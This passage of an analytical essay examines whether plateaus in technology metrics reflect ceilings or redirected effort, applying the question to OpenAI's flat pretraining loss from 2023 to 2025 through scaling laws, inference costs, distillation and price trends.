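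Technologies that went a long time between improvements tended to keep improving in large steps. If that pattern holds, a few flat years are weak evidence of a ceiling, because they are normal in technologies that later improve.

The follow-up also found that a technology improves in smaller steps, with longer waits between them, when it has more rivals. One explanation Sood and colleagues consider is that rival technologies divide a limited supply of money and researchers. They also argue that a new technology can change what older ones compete on. Makers of bulky cathode-ray monitors had competed mainly on screen resolution until flat screens offered compactness as well, and work on compactness may then have slowed progress on resolution. They make this argument to support one of their hypotheses, without measuring where the effort went.

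This design somewhat exaggerates how often performance was flat, for two reasons. First, the best product on sale improves only when somebody launches a better one, so a record of it moves in steps even if laboratories make steady progress. Second, the researchers counted a year with no record as flat if a later source confirmed that nothing had changed, but left it out if performance had risen in the meantime.

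The studies also track only one attribute per market, and they note that production limits, regulation or agreements between competitors can explain the flat years. They can show that plateaus often end, but not how many occurred because companies chose to put their effort elsewhere.

Other researchers still treat the S-curve as a real pattern. *Choosing Technology* (Gans, Kearney and colleagues, 2020) asks why technologies follow such regular curves if their development depends largely on entrepreneurs' choices. The two views are hard to compare, partly because the original S-curve plots performance against effort, while both of Sood's studies plot it against time.

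### The five cases

In the next table, "yes" is a result that favours redirected effort. An asterisk marks a result that points the wrong way.

| Headline metric | Companion | Frontier | Specialist | Effort | Timing | Return | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airliner speed | no* | yes | at a high price | yes | partly | not tried | Choice, close to an economic ceiling |
| Ship speed | yes | yes | at a high price | yes | partly* | yes | Choice |
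| Car power in the 1970s | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | Choice, partly forced by law |
| Processor clock speed | yes* | barely | at an extreme price | yes* | no | no | Economic ceiling with a physical cause |
| Phone megapixels | yes | yes | yes | unknown | unclear | yes | Choice |

The companion test gives a false negative for airliners if it covers only a single decade, because more economical designs did not reach the market until the 1980s. For ships, the timing test misleads an analyst who looks only at fuel prices and ignores the glut of idle ships.

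Clock speed is the most useful warning against relying on the two most commonly cited tests. It flattened because it hit a limit, but those tests would blame redirected effort, since chips became much more efficient and Intel openly moved its engineers. The specialist and return tests correctly indicate a ceiling, because higher speeds required extreme cooling or much more power.

None of the six tests would detect a change in how the metric is defined, which happened with both horsepower and megapixels. An analyst should therefore check the definition before running any of them.

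The table can't prove that the tests work, because the verdicts are based on much of the same evidence as the individual results, and the five cases are famous and have unusually good records.

### How far the tests should move an undecided reader

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a test result favors redirected effort over a ceiling. It is the chance of seeing the result if effort moved, divided by the chance of seeing it if the metric hit a ceiling. Multiplying the odds of redirected effort before the test by this ratio gives the odds after it.

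Suppose a reader thinks the two explanations are equally likely, so the odds are 1 to 1. The percentages in the second and third columns below are rough guesses informed by the five cases.

| Result | Chance if effort moved | Chance at a ceiling | Likelihood ratio | Reader's new probability that effort moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The companion metric sped up | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 60% |
| Spending on the headline metric also fell | 88% | 80% | 1.1 | 62% |
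| Specialists still get more at about the old price | 60% | 10% | 6 | 91% |

After the companion test, the odds favor redirected effort over a ceiling by 1.5 to 1, a probability of 60%. The fall in spending raises the odds only to 1.65 to 1, because a companion metric that has just sped up usually did so with money and staff taken from other work. Treating the two results as independent would count much of the same evidence twice. The specialist test is more informative because it is hard to pass at a true ceiling. It raises the odds to 9.9 to 1, a probability of 91%.

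If specialists could not get more at the old price, the ratio would be 40% divided by 90%, or 0.44. The reader's probability would fall from 62% to 42%, so this failure would outweigh both earlier favourable results.

The final probability depends on the guesses. It would be 77% if specialists had a 30% chance of getting more at a ceiling, instead of 10%. Selective reporting can also skew the result, because a company's defender can run all six tests and mention only the ones the company passed.

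### A choice, a ceiling or failed attempts

The calculation leaves out the possibility that engineers kept trying to improve the headline metric and failed, so evidence against a ceiling is not evidence that the producer chose to redirect effort. A producer may have wanted a better result, paid for the work and had the means to succeed, but picked a bad design or managed the project poorly. From outside, this looks much like a ceiling, because the producer spends money and the metric stays flat.

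The best way to recognise such a failure is to compare producers that had access to the same technology. Christensen's *Exploring the Limits of the Technology S-Curve. Part I* (1992) reports that some companies got far more performance out of existing components than others. If one company keeps improving by ordinary means, its rivals haven't reached a ceiling. Some of Intel's trouble in 2004 was of this kind, since AMD faced the same limit on voltage but had much less trouble with leakage.

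A mistaken belief that a technology has reached its ceiling can also cause effort to be redirected. *Technology Evolution* points out that technical development depends on the opportunities that companies perceive, which they can misjudge. Managers may see a project fail, conclude that the technology has matured and move the staff elsewhere. According to *Exploring the Limits of the Technology S-Curve. Part I*, a lack of progress may be the result of a forecast that a technology is maturing, rather than the reason for the forecast. The metric then stays flat because the staff were moved, but the managers sincerely describe it as a ceiling, and nobody is still working on the problem to prove them wrong.

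Failed attempts also call for a different remedy, because giving the same team more money may achieve nothing while a competitor with a better design succeeds. A failed training run and one that nobody attempted both leave the best published pretraining loss for a language model unchanged, so outsiders who see only that figure can't tell them apart.

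## What AI developers trade against lower pretraining loss

A developer's pretraining loss can stay flat even when the developer has hit no limit and no training run has failed, because the model with the lowest loss may be too slow and expensive to sell. A company trains a model once but may run it billions of times, and customers notice its price and speed but don't see its loss.

### How loss depends on size and data

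In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models to find the best way to use a given amount of compute. Researchers call the result the Chinchilla scaling law, after a model the team trained with it:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the pretraining loss, N is the number of parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from limited data. A, B, α and β are constants that researchers fit to the results of training runs.

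Some of the constants that Hoffmann's team published were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, worked out the losses of 240 models from the colours of the points in a published chart and fitted the equation again:

L = 1.8172 + 482.01 / N^0.3478 + 2085.43 / D^0.3658

The original team had rounded its constants too much, and its fitting program had stopped too early. Its constants imply that a developer should use about 70 training tokens per parameter, while the corrected ones imply about 20, the ratio the team used for Chinchilla. These constants apply to one type of model and one collection of text, so the losses they predict aren't comparable with the ones OpenAI reports for its own code.

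Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per parameter. The corrected formula gives it a loss of 1.974. Training takes roughly 6 FLOP per parameter per token, or 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP in total here. Doubling both the parameters and the data would take four times as much compute and lower the loss to 1.940, less than 2%. It would also double the compute for every answer, because running a model takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token.

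### A smaller model trained for longer

A developer can reach the same loss with a smaller model by training it on more data. The three models in the table all have a loss of 1.974 by the corrected formula. A user's question and the answer are assumed to take 1,000 tokens in total.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Compute per answer (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ |
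| 35 billion | 3.6 trillion | 7.7 × 10²³ | 0.7 × 10¹⁴ |
| 20 billion | 16.2 trillion | 19.5 × 10²³ | 0.4 × 10¹⁴ |

The 35-billion model takes 30% more compute to train than the 70-billion one but half as much per answer. It makes up for the extra training after

1.8 × 10²³ / (0.7 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 2.5 billion answers

A service with 100 million users who each ask five questions a day would reach that point in five days. The 20-billion-parameter model would overtake the 35-billion-parameter one after 39 billion answers, which would take about 11 weeks. According to the formula, a model with fewer than about 11 billion parameters could never reach this loss, however much data it was trained on.

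*Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (Sardana, Portes and colleagues, 2024) works out this trade-off in general. In one example, a developer wants the quality of a 30-billion-parameter Chinchilla-style model and expects to process 10 trillion tokens for users. It can save 28% of its total compute by training a 13.6-billion-parameter model on 2.84 times as much data. The paper uses the original constants, so the exact savings would change with the corrected ones.

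Counting FLOP understates the advantage of small models, because chips are much less efficient at generating text than at training. Sardana and colleagues assume that chips achieve 50% of their peak speed in training but only 1% when generating text, though large providers probably do better than 1%. If every token in the example cost 50 times as much per FLOP as in training, the 35-billion-parameter model would become cheaper overall after only 51 million answers.

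The researchers also trained 47 small models on up to 10,000 tokens per parameter. Loss was still falling at the highest ratios, but more slowly than a formula fitted to ordinary training runs predicts. The 20-billion-parameter model in the table, with about 800 tokens per parameter, would therefore probably need even more data than the table shows.

Developers often generate several answers and use the best one, which favours small models even more. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) extends the scaling law to this case. On a fixed budget per question, a 7-billion-parameter model can make ten attempts for every one by a 70-billion-parameter model. If each attempt has a 20% chance of being right and the attempts are independent, at least one of the ten is right 89% of the time. Roberts and colleagues conclude that developers should train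 even smaller models on even more data. However, their largest model had fewer than a billion parameters, and generating several answers only helps if someone or something can pick out the right one.

Training small models for longer cannot by itself explain a long plateau in pretraining loss, because it raises the loss only slightly. With the compute used to train the 35-billion-parameter model, a developer could have trained a larger model to a loss of 1.967 instead of 1.974. Even with the compute used for the 20-billion-parameter model, a larger model would have reached only 1.944. A developer gives up a larger reduction in loss by not increasing training compute at all.

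### Why large models are slow

A language model writes one token at a time. For each one, the chip has to read the model's weights (most of its parameters) from memory, along with a cache of stored results from the conversation so far. On a single chip, memory usually sets the pace:

time per token = (size of weights + size of caches) / memory bandwidth

Memory bandwidth is the amount of data the chip can read per second. Suppose the 35-billion-parameter model takes up 35 gigabytes (GB) and each conversation's cache takes up 0.3 GB. An Nvidia H100 chip has 80 GB of memory and reads up to 3,300 GB a second, so reading the model and one user's cache takes at least 10.7 milliseconds per token. The arithmetic takes less than a tenth of a millisecond, which leaves most of the chip idle.

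The provider can use the idle capacity by serving many users in one batch. The chip reads the weights once for the whole batch, so each extra user adds only the time to read their cache. The next table assumes that an H100 rents for $2 an hour, as *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) does.

| Users in the batch | Time per token | Tokens per second for each user | Cost per million tokens |
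|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.7 ms | 93 | $5.94 |
| 10 | 11.5 ms | 87 | $0.64 |
| 100 | 19.7 ms | 51 | $0.11 |

By the formula above, serving 100 users instead of one cuts the cost per user by 98% and the speed for each user by 46%. Real systems save less. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026) cites an experiment in which going from 8 to 48 simultaneous requests cut the cost per request by a factor of 2.6, compared with 4.5 by the formula.

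Batching also helps much less with long conversations, because each user has a separate cache. For Mistral Large 2, a model with 123 billion parameters, Erdil calculates that a conversation of 100,000 tokens needs a 36 GB cache. Reading that cache costs about $6 per million tokens generated, however many users share the chip.

A provider can speed up a model by splitting it across several chips so that each reads only part of the weights. The chips then have to exchange results several times in each layer, and each exchange causes a delay. Erdil finds that in short conversations at large scale, these delays limit speed more than memory bandwidth does. Doubling the bandwidth alone would cut the time per token by about 20% at most. Adding chips eventually makes the model slower. In the simplest version of his theory, Meta's Llama 3 70B reaches its top speed of 234 tokens per second with 26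 chips.

As a rough rule, a model's top speed falls with the square root of its parameter count, so a model four times as large runs half as fast. Google's measurements of three versions of its PaLM model fit this rule well. The shortest times per token were 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds for 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters.

### Paying for speed

Providers trade speed against cost when they choose a batch size, much as shipping lines do when they choose how fast to sail. Some sell a fast mode, which gives quicker answers from the same model at a higher price. Smaller batches are one way to provide it. In the example, cutting the batch from 100 users to 10 makes the model 1.7 times as fast, but each token costs 5.8 times as much.

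Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much customers value speed. Erdil assumes that the value of a token grows as a power of the speed, and finds that a power of about 3 fits the speeds and prices on the market in 2024. At that power, a token that arrives 1.7 times as fast is worth about five times as much. That is less than the extra cost, so a typical customer would choose the large batch. Customers who value speed a little more would pay for the fast mode.

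Other methods shift the trade-off frontier. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all at once. The large model accepts or replaces each draft token in a way that leaves its output probabilities unchanged. Erdil estimates that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B can run about twice as fast at a similar cost if it accepts 80% of the draft tokens.

A mixture-of-experts model consists partly of separate blocks called experts and uses only a few of them for each token. It can therefore have many parameters without needing as much arithmetic. The saving in memory reads is smaller, because the users in a batch need different experts. If each token uses one expert in 16, chosen at random, the share of experts that a chip has to read for a batch of b users is

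1 − (1 − 1/16)^b

That is 6% for one user, 64% for 16 users and almost 100% for 100 users. Even so, Erdil estimates that DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, can run at 116 tokens per second for $1.10 per million tokens. He estimates 61 tokens per second and $1.31 for Llama 3.1 405B, which uses all its parameters for every token. Developers can therefore use this method to lower the loss without making answers more expensive.

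### What customers pay for

Developers often sell the same generation of model in several sizes, such as OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026), which compared models on data-analysis tasks, collected list prices on 6 October 2026 that ranged from $0.06 to $10 per million tokens of input (the text a user sends) and from $0.40 to $50 per million tokens of output. A task cost $8.46 on average with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and at most $0.055, about 150 times less, with the Chinese model GLM.

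Output costs more than input because a chip can process input tokens in parallel but has to generate output one token at a time. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, according to *PCF All The Way Down* (2026). Input that OpenAI has already processed and cached costs $0.20 per million tokens.

Many models also have an effort setting that controls how much they reason before answering. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) tested Kimi K3 on five programming tasks. On four of them, it nearly always succeeded at every effort level when given a well-structured task description. On one of those four, when the model saw only the original bug report, it succeeded 47% of the time at low effort and 99% at high effort. Users can therefore sometimes choose between paying for more reasoning and writing a clearer request, with no change to the pretrained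 model.

OpenAI instead chose a very large model for GPT-4.5, which it released in February 2025 at $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens. These were 15 times the input price and 10 times the output price of the GPT-4o version used in ChatGPT. Chief executive Sam Altman praised GPT-4.5 as "a different kind of intelligence" but also called it giant and expensive. In July, OpenAI withdrew it from its service for software developers and recommended GPT-4.1, which was much cheaper and about as good or better at many tasks.

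GPT-4.5 was offered only briefly, which suggests that few developers thought its extra quality was worth the price. It doesn't show what they would have paid if there had been no cheaper model of similar ability. The price may also have reflected a shortage of chips, since Altman said at the launch that OpenAI had run out of them.

### How fast prices have fallen

The price of a fixed level of ability has fallen quickly, though researchers disagree about the rate. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, estimate that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), they attribute a factor of about 1.3 a year to cheaper hardware and about 3 to better algorithms, which multiply to 3.9. Competition that lowers providers' profits presumably accounts for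 some of the rest.

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, finds that the price of a given ability fell much more slowly, by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026. Zhu estimated this using hedonic regression on 21,024 list prices and an ability score for each model based on many benchmarks. The price of an existing model fell by only 7% a year. The improvement came from new models that offered more ability at similar prices, and in the main estimate it all happened in 2025.

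| Source | What the estimate follows | Yearly fall in price |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | A fixed benchmark score | 5 to 10 times |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | Tokens from a model that reaches a fixed benchmark score | 9 to 900 times, depending on the score |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Completing a fixed task | 13 times |
| Zhu | Tokens from all models on sale, adjusted for ability | About 1.7 times |
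| Zhu | Completing a fixed set of tasks | No clear fall |

The studies cover different periods, and most track the cheapest model that reaches a certain score, while Zhu's index covers the whole market. This difference in coverage can't fully explain the gap between their estimates, because Zhu also tracked the cheapest of the more capable models, and their prices fell by only 37% to 57% a year. Zhu's index is also sensitive to its ability scores. Leaving out six benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data hardly changed the ranking of the models, but it lowered the main estimate of the price decline from 40% to 29% a year, and the data no longer ruled out a price rise.

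Prices per token and per task can move in opposite directions, because a task's cost is the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens. If the price falls from $10 to $2 per million tokens but a new reasoning model writes 50,000 tokens instead of 5,000, the cost of the task rises from 5 cents to 10. The number of tokens also varies between attempts, and *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that programming agents (models that work through a task in many steps) didn't succeed more often when they used more tokens.

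The cost of a task can also fall faster than the price per token, for example when a cheap model can do a task that used to require an expensive one. Epoch AI accounts for this in its estimate for tasks by comparing models at different reasoning settings and token budgets. Zhu's estimate for tasks uses token counts measured only once, in mid-2026, and includes just 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's list of the cheapest ways to reach each level of performance. Zhu accepts that this estimate can't test Epoch AI's result.

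Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of using the best models is meanwhile growing by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because the models are bigger and reason for longer. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that costs per task have risen because models now complete longer tasks. It estimates that the best models cost about 3% as much as a person on tasks so long that the models succeed only half the time, and that this percentage hasn't increased. A developer can therefore earn money from a more expensive model if it can do work that cheaper ones can't.

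### Training a cheap model from an expensive one

Distillation weakens the argument that serving costs hold back pretraining. A developer trains a large model, the teacher, and then uses it to train a smaller student. The student learns to match the probabilities the teacher gives to each possible next token, or learns from text the teacher wrote. Customers use only the student, so the teacher can be slow and expensive to run.

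Once the teacher exists, producing the student takes little additional compute. For example, training a 700-billion-parameter teacher on 14 trillion tokens takes 5.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Using the teacher to calculate probabilities for the 3.6 trillion training tokens of a 35-billion-parameter student adds about 9%, and training the student adds a little over 1%.

Epoch AI suggests that OpenAI kept GPT-5's pretraining small partly to make the model cheaper to run. But Epoch AI isn't sure how much serving costs mattered, because OpenAI could have pretrained a larger model and distilled it.

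A student model probably can't keep everything its teacher learned. Under the scaling law, the 700-billion-parameter teacher would have a loss of 1.886, while a 35-billion-parameter model couldn't get below 1.921 even with unlimited data. The law describes ordinary training, so distillation might do somewhat better. Still, if customers will only pay for small models, a developer loses part of the benefit of a better teacher.

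The teacher also has to be worth training. In the example, training it takes 100 times as much compute as training Chinchilla did, and the developer could use that compute for post-training or experiments instead. Serving costs therefore explain why a developer would stop lowering its pretraining loss only if the developer also had a better use for the compute.

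## Why OpenAI's pretraining loss barely fell from 2023 to 2025

In 2024, OpenAI also began using its compute to train models that reason before they answer. Outsiders could only guess how this affected pretraining, since developers kept their losses secret. In November 2026, OpenAI published loss figures for its models back to GPT-3.5. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, replied in December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which gave a loss curve for the Claude models and compared both companies' losses with their models' abilities.

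The table uses OpenAI's figures for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The other numbers come from Kaplan's comparison, as reported by Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, and by the Chinese technology site IT之家. AECI is Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score per model.

| Model | Released | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
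| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 0.99 | – |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 0.91 | – |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | late 2024 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-5.2 | late 2025 | close to GPT-4's | – |

The last entry is thezvi's reading of OpenAI's chart. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fitted a line to the chart and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026. That average includes the large drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Between GPT-4 and o3, loss fell by only about 0.004 a year.

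The claim that OpenAI redirected its effort rests on four premises:

1. The loss really was flat, and the measurement did not hide an improvement.
2. The models became more capable in the same years.
3. OpenAI put its effort elsewhere because that paid better, not because its attempts at pretraining had failed.
4. The loss could have fallen further with the methods of the time.

### Could the measurement have hidden an improvement?

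OpenAI changed its tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and even a small change could have hidden an improvement. If the new tokenizer splits OpenAI's code into 3% fewer tokens, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 is equivalent to 0.877 per GPT-4 token (0.904 × 0.97). That hidden improvement would be about as large as the visible one from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5. With 10% fewer tokens, the equivalent loss would be 0.814, and there would have been no plateau between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

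OpenAI's published figures may already correct for the tokenizer change. If they don't, the error affects only comparisons between models from before and after the change. As far as outsiders know, OpenAI kept the new tokenizer for its later models, so the change can't explain why the loss stayed near 0.90 from May 2024 until late 2025. The plateau is therefore well supported for those 19 months, but less so for the 14 months before them.

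Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, suggests a measure that avoids the problem, in a post that thezvi quotes. It divides the error by the length of the text in bytes, the units in which computers store characters:

bits per byte = loss / (ln 2 × average bytes per token)

At four bytes per token, a loss of 0.904 is 0.326 bits per byte. A tokenizer with longer tokens raises the loss and the bytes per token in the same proportion, so the bits per byte don't change.

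According to thezvi, OpenAI admits that the test text is also small, which makes the averages less certain. Suppose the text has 100,000 tokens and the loss on single tokens has a standard deviation of 2. The average then has a standard error of 2/√100,000, or about 0.006, which is as large as the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. But all the models predict the same text, so a difficult file raises every model's loss, and the differences between models are more reliable than the losses themselves. If the difference between two models has a standard deviation of 0.5 per token, its standard error is below 0.002. The real error is somewhat larger because difficult tokens tend to occur together. Chance could have changed the order of GPT-4o and o3, but another drop of 0.08 would very probably have been visible.

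A more serious weakness is that the text consists entirely of OpenAI's own code. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, chose it because the company relies on this figure most. He grants that loss on code is a poor guide to the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given what those models were trained on. The same problem could affect later models to a lesser degree. Adding speech, pictures or more languages to the training data may improve a model without lowering its loss on code, and GPT-4o did handle speech and pictures. OpenAI's figures establish that progress in predicting code levelled off, but they make it only plausible that progress in pretraining as a whole did too.

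The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's loss curve is an artefact of how the company measured it. thezvi doubts this but considers it possible. Microsoft has since tested its own model, MAI-2 Base, on OpenAI's text with the same tokenizer, and reports a loss of 0.819, about the same as the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A gross error in the test is less likely now that a second company has obtained a plausible value with it, but Microsoft's result doesn't verify the figures for 2023 to 2025.

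Finally, the plateau could be misleading because the floor on the loss is unknown. Pachocki argues that near the floor, smaller reductions in loss correspond to larger gains in intelligence. OpenAI's later figures make it very unlikely that the tiny drop from GPT-4o to o3 was a large advance of this kind. The company has since reached a loss of about 0.76, so the floor must be lower than that, and GPT-4o was at least 0.144 above the floor. The drop of 0.002 to o3 closed at most 1.4% of that distance. GPT-4.5 closed up to 19%, so its improvement may have been more important than it looks on the chart.

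### Ability rose while the loss stayed flat

OpenAI's models gained 22 points on AECI between GPT-4o and o3, while their pretraining loss barely fell. Anthropic's models followed the same pattern. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, its October 2024 update (often called 3.6) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet have nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Each company measures loss on its own data, so only the shapes of the two loss curves are comparable.

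GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss to three decimal places, probably because OpenAI built both on one pretrained model. If so, the flat part of the chart contains fewer pretraining runs than points, and OpenAI may have made few new attempts to lower the loss, rather than many that all ended at 0.90. That would fit well with OpenAI having moved its effort to other goals, but it would also mean that there is less independent evidence for the plateau than there seems to be.

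The AECI scores also have weaknesses. Anthropic competes with OpenAI, and Kaplan used these scores to argue that loss is an inadequate measure. The size of a point depends on how the index combines its benchmarks, so a 22-point gain doesn't correspond to a fixed increase in ability. Reinforcement learning works best on tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming, and many benchmarks consist of such tasks. Scores may therefore have risen faster than the models' usefulness for other work.

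Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) provides a check that doesn't depend on Anthropic. It fitted several curves to each of four measures of ability, including a straight line and a curve that steepens over time, and compared how well each curve predicted results left out of the fitting. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributes to reasoning models. The fourth did not, so the faster progress may have been limited to some kinds of ability. Ability and loss would have diverged even without acceleration, as long as models kept improving at the old rate.

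### Cheaper models first, then reasoning

The shift to reasoning models can't explain the start of the plateau. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and OpenAI didn't release a reasoning model until September 2024. If effort moved away from lowering the loss before then, it must have gone to something other than reasoning.

The engineering effort probably went into making models cheaper. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it*, published in December 2024, describes a year in which the leading developers released small models that were surprisingly good, but no large ones that were dramatically better. Anthropic said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat its previous best model, Claude 3 Opus, on several benchmarks. It charged $15 per million output tokens for the newer model and $75 for the older one. Google said that its small Gemini 2.0 Flash beat the mid-sized Gemini 1.5 Pro on key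 benchmarks. Customers could now get the previous year's best performance at a fraction of the price, even if the loss didn't change.

Reasoning then gave developers a way to make models much more capable without pretraining a new one. Kaplan's figures give a rough idea of the gains. On AECI, GPT-4.5 scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o, o1 scored 15.5 points higher and o3 scored 22 points higher. GPT-4.5 was also far more expensive to use than GPT-4o. OpenAI hasn't published what it spent on each model, so the marginal returns can't be compared properly. Differences in ordinary post-training may also account for some of GPT-4.5's 10-point gain.

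GPT-5 is the best evidence that OpenAI chose not to pursue the lowest possible loss. OpenAI had released GPT-4.5 only six months earlier, so it knew how to train a model with a lower loss. According to Epoch AI's earlier analysis, it instead put its effort into post-training a smaller model, and GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5.

Epoch AI's figure for GPT-5's training compute is an outside estimate, and such estimates can be badly wrong. According to Faisal, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, far less than outsiders had assumed. If outsiders also overestimated GPT-4.5's compute, the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 could be smaller than Epoch AI thinks.

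OpenAI may also have had less choice than this account suggests. *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform* argues that OpenAI lacks large numbers of Google's AI chips and has to wait for new Nvidia systems before it can serve larger flagship models to all its users. Nesov expects OpenAI to reach the position that Google and Anthropic hold in 2026 and 2027 only around 2028 or 2029. His argument is about later models, but a shortage of suitable chips could also have affected OpenAI's decisions in 2025. Post-training a small model would then have been the best option available, but OpenAI would have chosen differently with unlimited hardware.

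Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes OpenAI's chart as support for his 2025 view that pretraining was still improving but had become boring while most of the attention went to reinforcement learning. The loss did stay nearly level from 2023 to 2025, so his title fits the whole chart better than it fits those years. A shift in attention also doesn't show that money or staff moved.

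Pachocki attributes the steep fall in loss in 2026 mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and some of that work must have started during the plateau. OpenAI therefore probably moved compute away from pretraining its next products while some of its researchers kept looking for better pretraining methods. Outsiders who follow only the loss of released models can't see such work until a new model uses it.

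### Reports of disappointing training runs

At the end of 2024, many people gave a different explanation, that larger training runs had stopped producing worthwhile gains. Understanding AI summarises the reports behind it. Bloomberg wrote that a coming version of Google's Gemini was not meeting the company's expectations, and that Anthropic had delayed Claude 3.5 Opus, the largest model in its family. The Information reported that Orion, the OpenAI model that became GPT-4.5, was better than earlier models, but that the improvement was far smaller than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

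In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (January 2025), Caputo described growing evidence that pretraining "may be hitting a wall" and that the major companies were turning to reasoning instead. He pointed out that governments were about to set rules for AI on the assumption that larger pretraining runs were the way to build more advanced models.

The research firm SemiAnalysis disputed the reports about Anthropic. It said Claude 3.5 Opus had trained well and improved as much as its size would predict, but that Anthropic kept it for internal use, to write training data for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and help judge Sonnet's answers. Understanding AI's writer thought SemiAnalysis was hinting that OpenAI had done something similar with Orion. If this kind of distillation works well, a developer has little reason to sell the large model.

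Both accounts rely on sources inside the companies that outsiders can't check. The public would also see the same thing under either account, because the large model would not be released. Anthropic removed the promise of a release "later this year" from its website, which it might have done after either a failure or a change of plan.

OpenAI's GPT-4.5 lowered the loss by about 0.034 compared with GPT-4, or by 0.028 compared with GPT-4o. GPT-4 had lowered it by 0.08 compared with GPT-3.5. The Information's description of a smaller improvement therefore seems right, although this is only a partial check because The Information used GPT-3 for comparison, not GPT-3.5.

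A small improvement may still be what the money should have bought. The corrected Chinchilla formula predicts how the part of the loss above the floor shrinks if a developer divides its compute between model size and data in the best way:

loss above the floor ∝ compute^(−0.178)

Ten times as much compute would remove about a third of the gap between a model's loss and the floor. GPT-4 was at least 0.15 above the floor. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4.5's compute, but if it was ten times GPT-4's, GPT-4.5's loss should have been at least 0.05 lower than GPT-4's, or 0.86 at most. Its actual loss was 0.876, which suggests that the run fell somewhat short of the expected improvement.

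This result is uncertain because the exponent comes from different models and text, and because the tokenizer changed. If the new tokenizer produces 3% fewer tokens, GPT-4's loss in the new tokens would be 0.938. The improvement would then be 0.062, about what the formula predicts if the floor is just under 0.76. If the floor is lower, GPT-4.5 still improved less than predicted. The floor probably is lower, since OpenAI expects future models to reach 0.68 to 0.70, so the loss figures weakly support the view that GPT-4.5 was a disappointment.

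OpenAI completed a large model, GPT-4.5, and sold it. The training run cost more than it was worth, but the model had the lowest loss the company had yet recorded for a product. This is evidence against the stronger claim that OpenAI spent two years trying and failing to scale up pretraining, then turned to reasoning because nothing else worked. The long wait for GPT-4.5 does fit that claim, and there may have been failed runs that OpenAI never mentioned.

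### How far the loss could have fallen

GPT-4.5 shows that the loss could fall below 0.90. Its loss was 0.028 nats per token lower than GPT-4o's. Over a typical passage of 1,000 tokens, that adds up to 28 nats, so GPT-4.5 gave the whole passage a probability more than a trillion (e²⁸) times as high as GPT-4o did.

Reasoning was more useful to users than this large difference in prediction. o3 had a higher loss than GPT-4.5 but scored 12 points more on AECI. OpenAI could in principle have combined the two advantages by training GPT-4.5 to reason as thoroughly as o3. It never sold such a model, so nobody outside the company knows how good it would have been or how much it would have cost to run.

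Better methods could also have lowered the loss. Infobae's *Un exinvestigador de Anthropic dijo que un gráfico de su salida* (2026) describes a slide that Anthropic reportedly showed investors before it sold shares to the public. The slide plots the company's "compute multiplier" for pretraining on code, which rises from July 2024 to October 2026. Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown explained that a multiplier of 4 means training the same model with a quarter of the compute. A developer could instead use the same compute to train a better model. By the Chinchilla exponent, a multiplier of 4 would then remove about 22% of the loss above the floor.

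If OpenAI made similar progress, it could choose between a lower loss and a cheaper model, much as aircraft designers could use NASA's supercritical wing for speed or for economy. The slide is weak evidence because its vertical axis has no numbers and, according to a footnote, its points are only illustrative and based on internal approximations. Omar Khattab of MIT said this left the chart with no content, while a former Anthropic employee replied that such footnotes are routine legal language. Nobody has independently confirmed where the slide came from.

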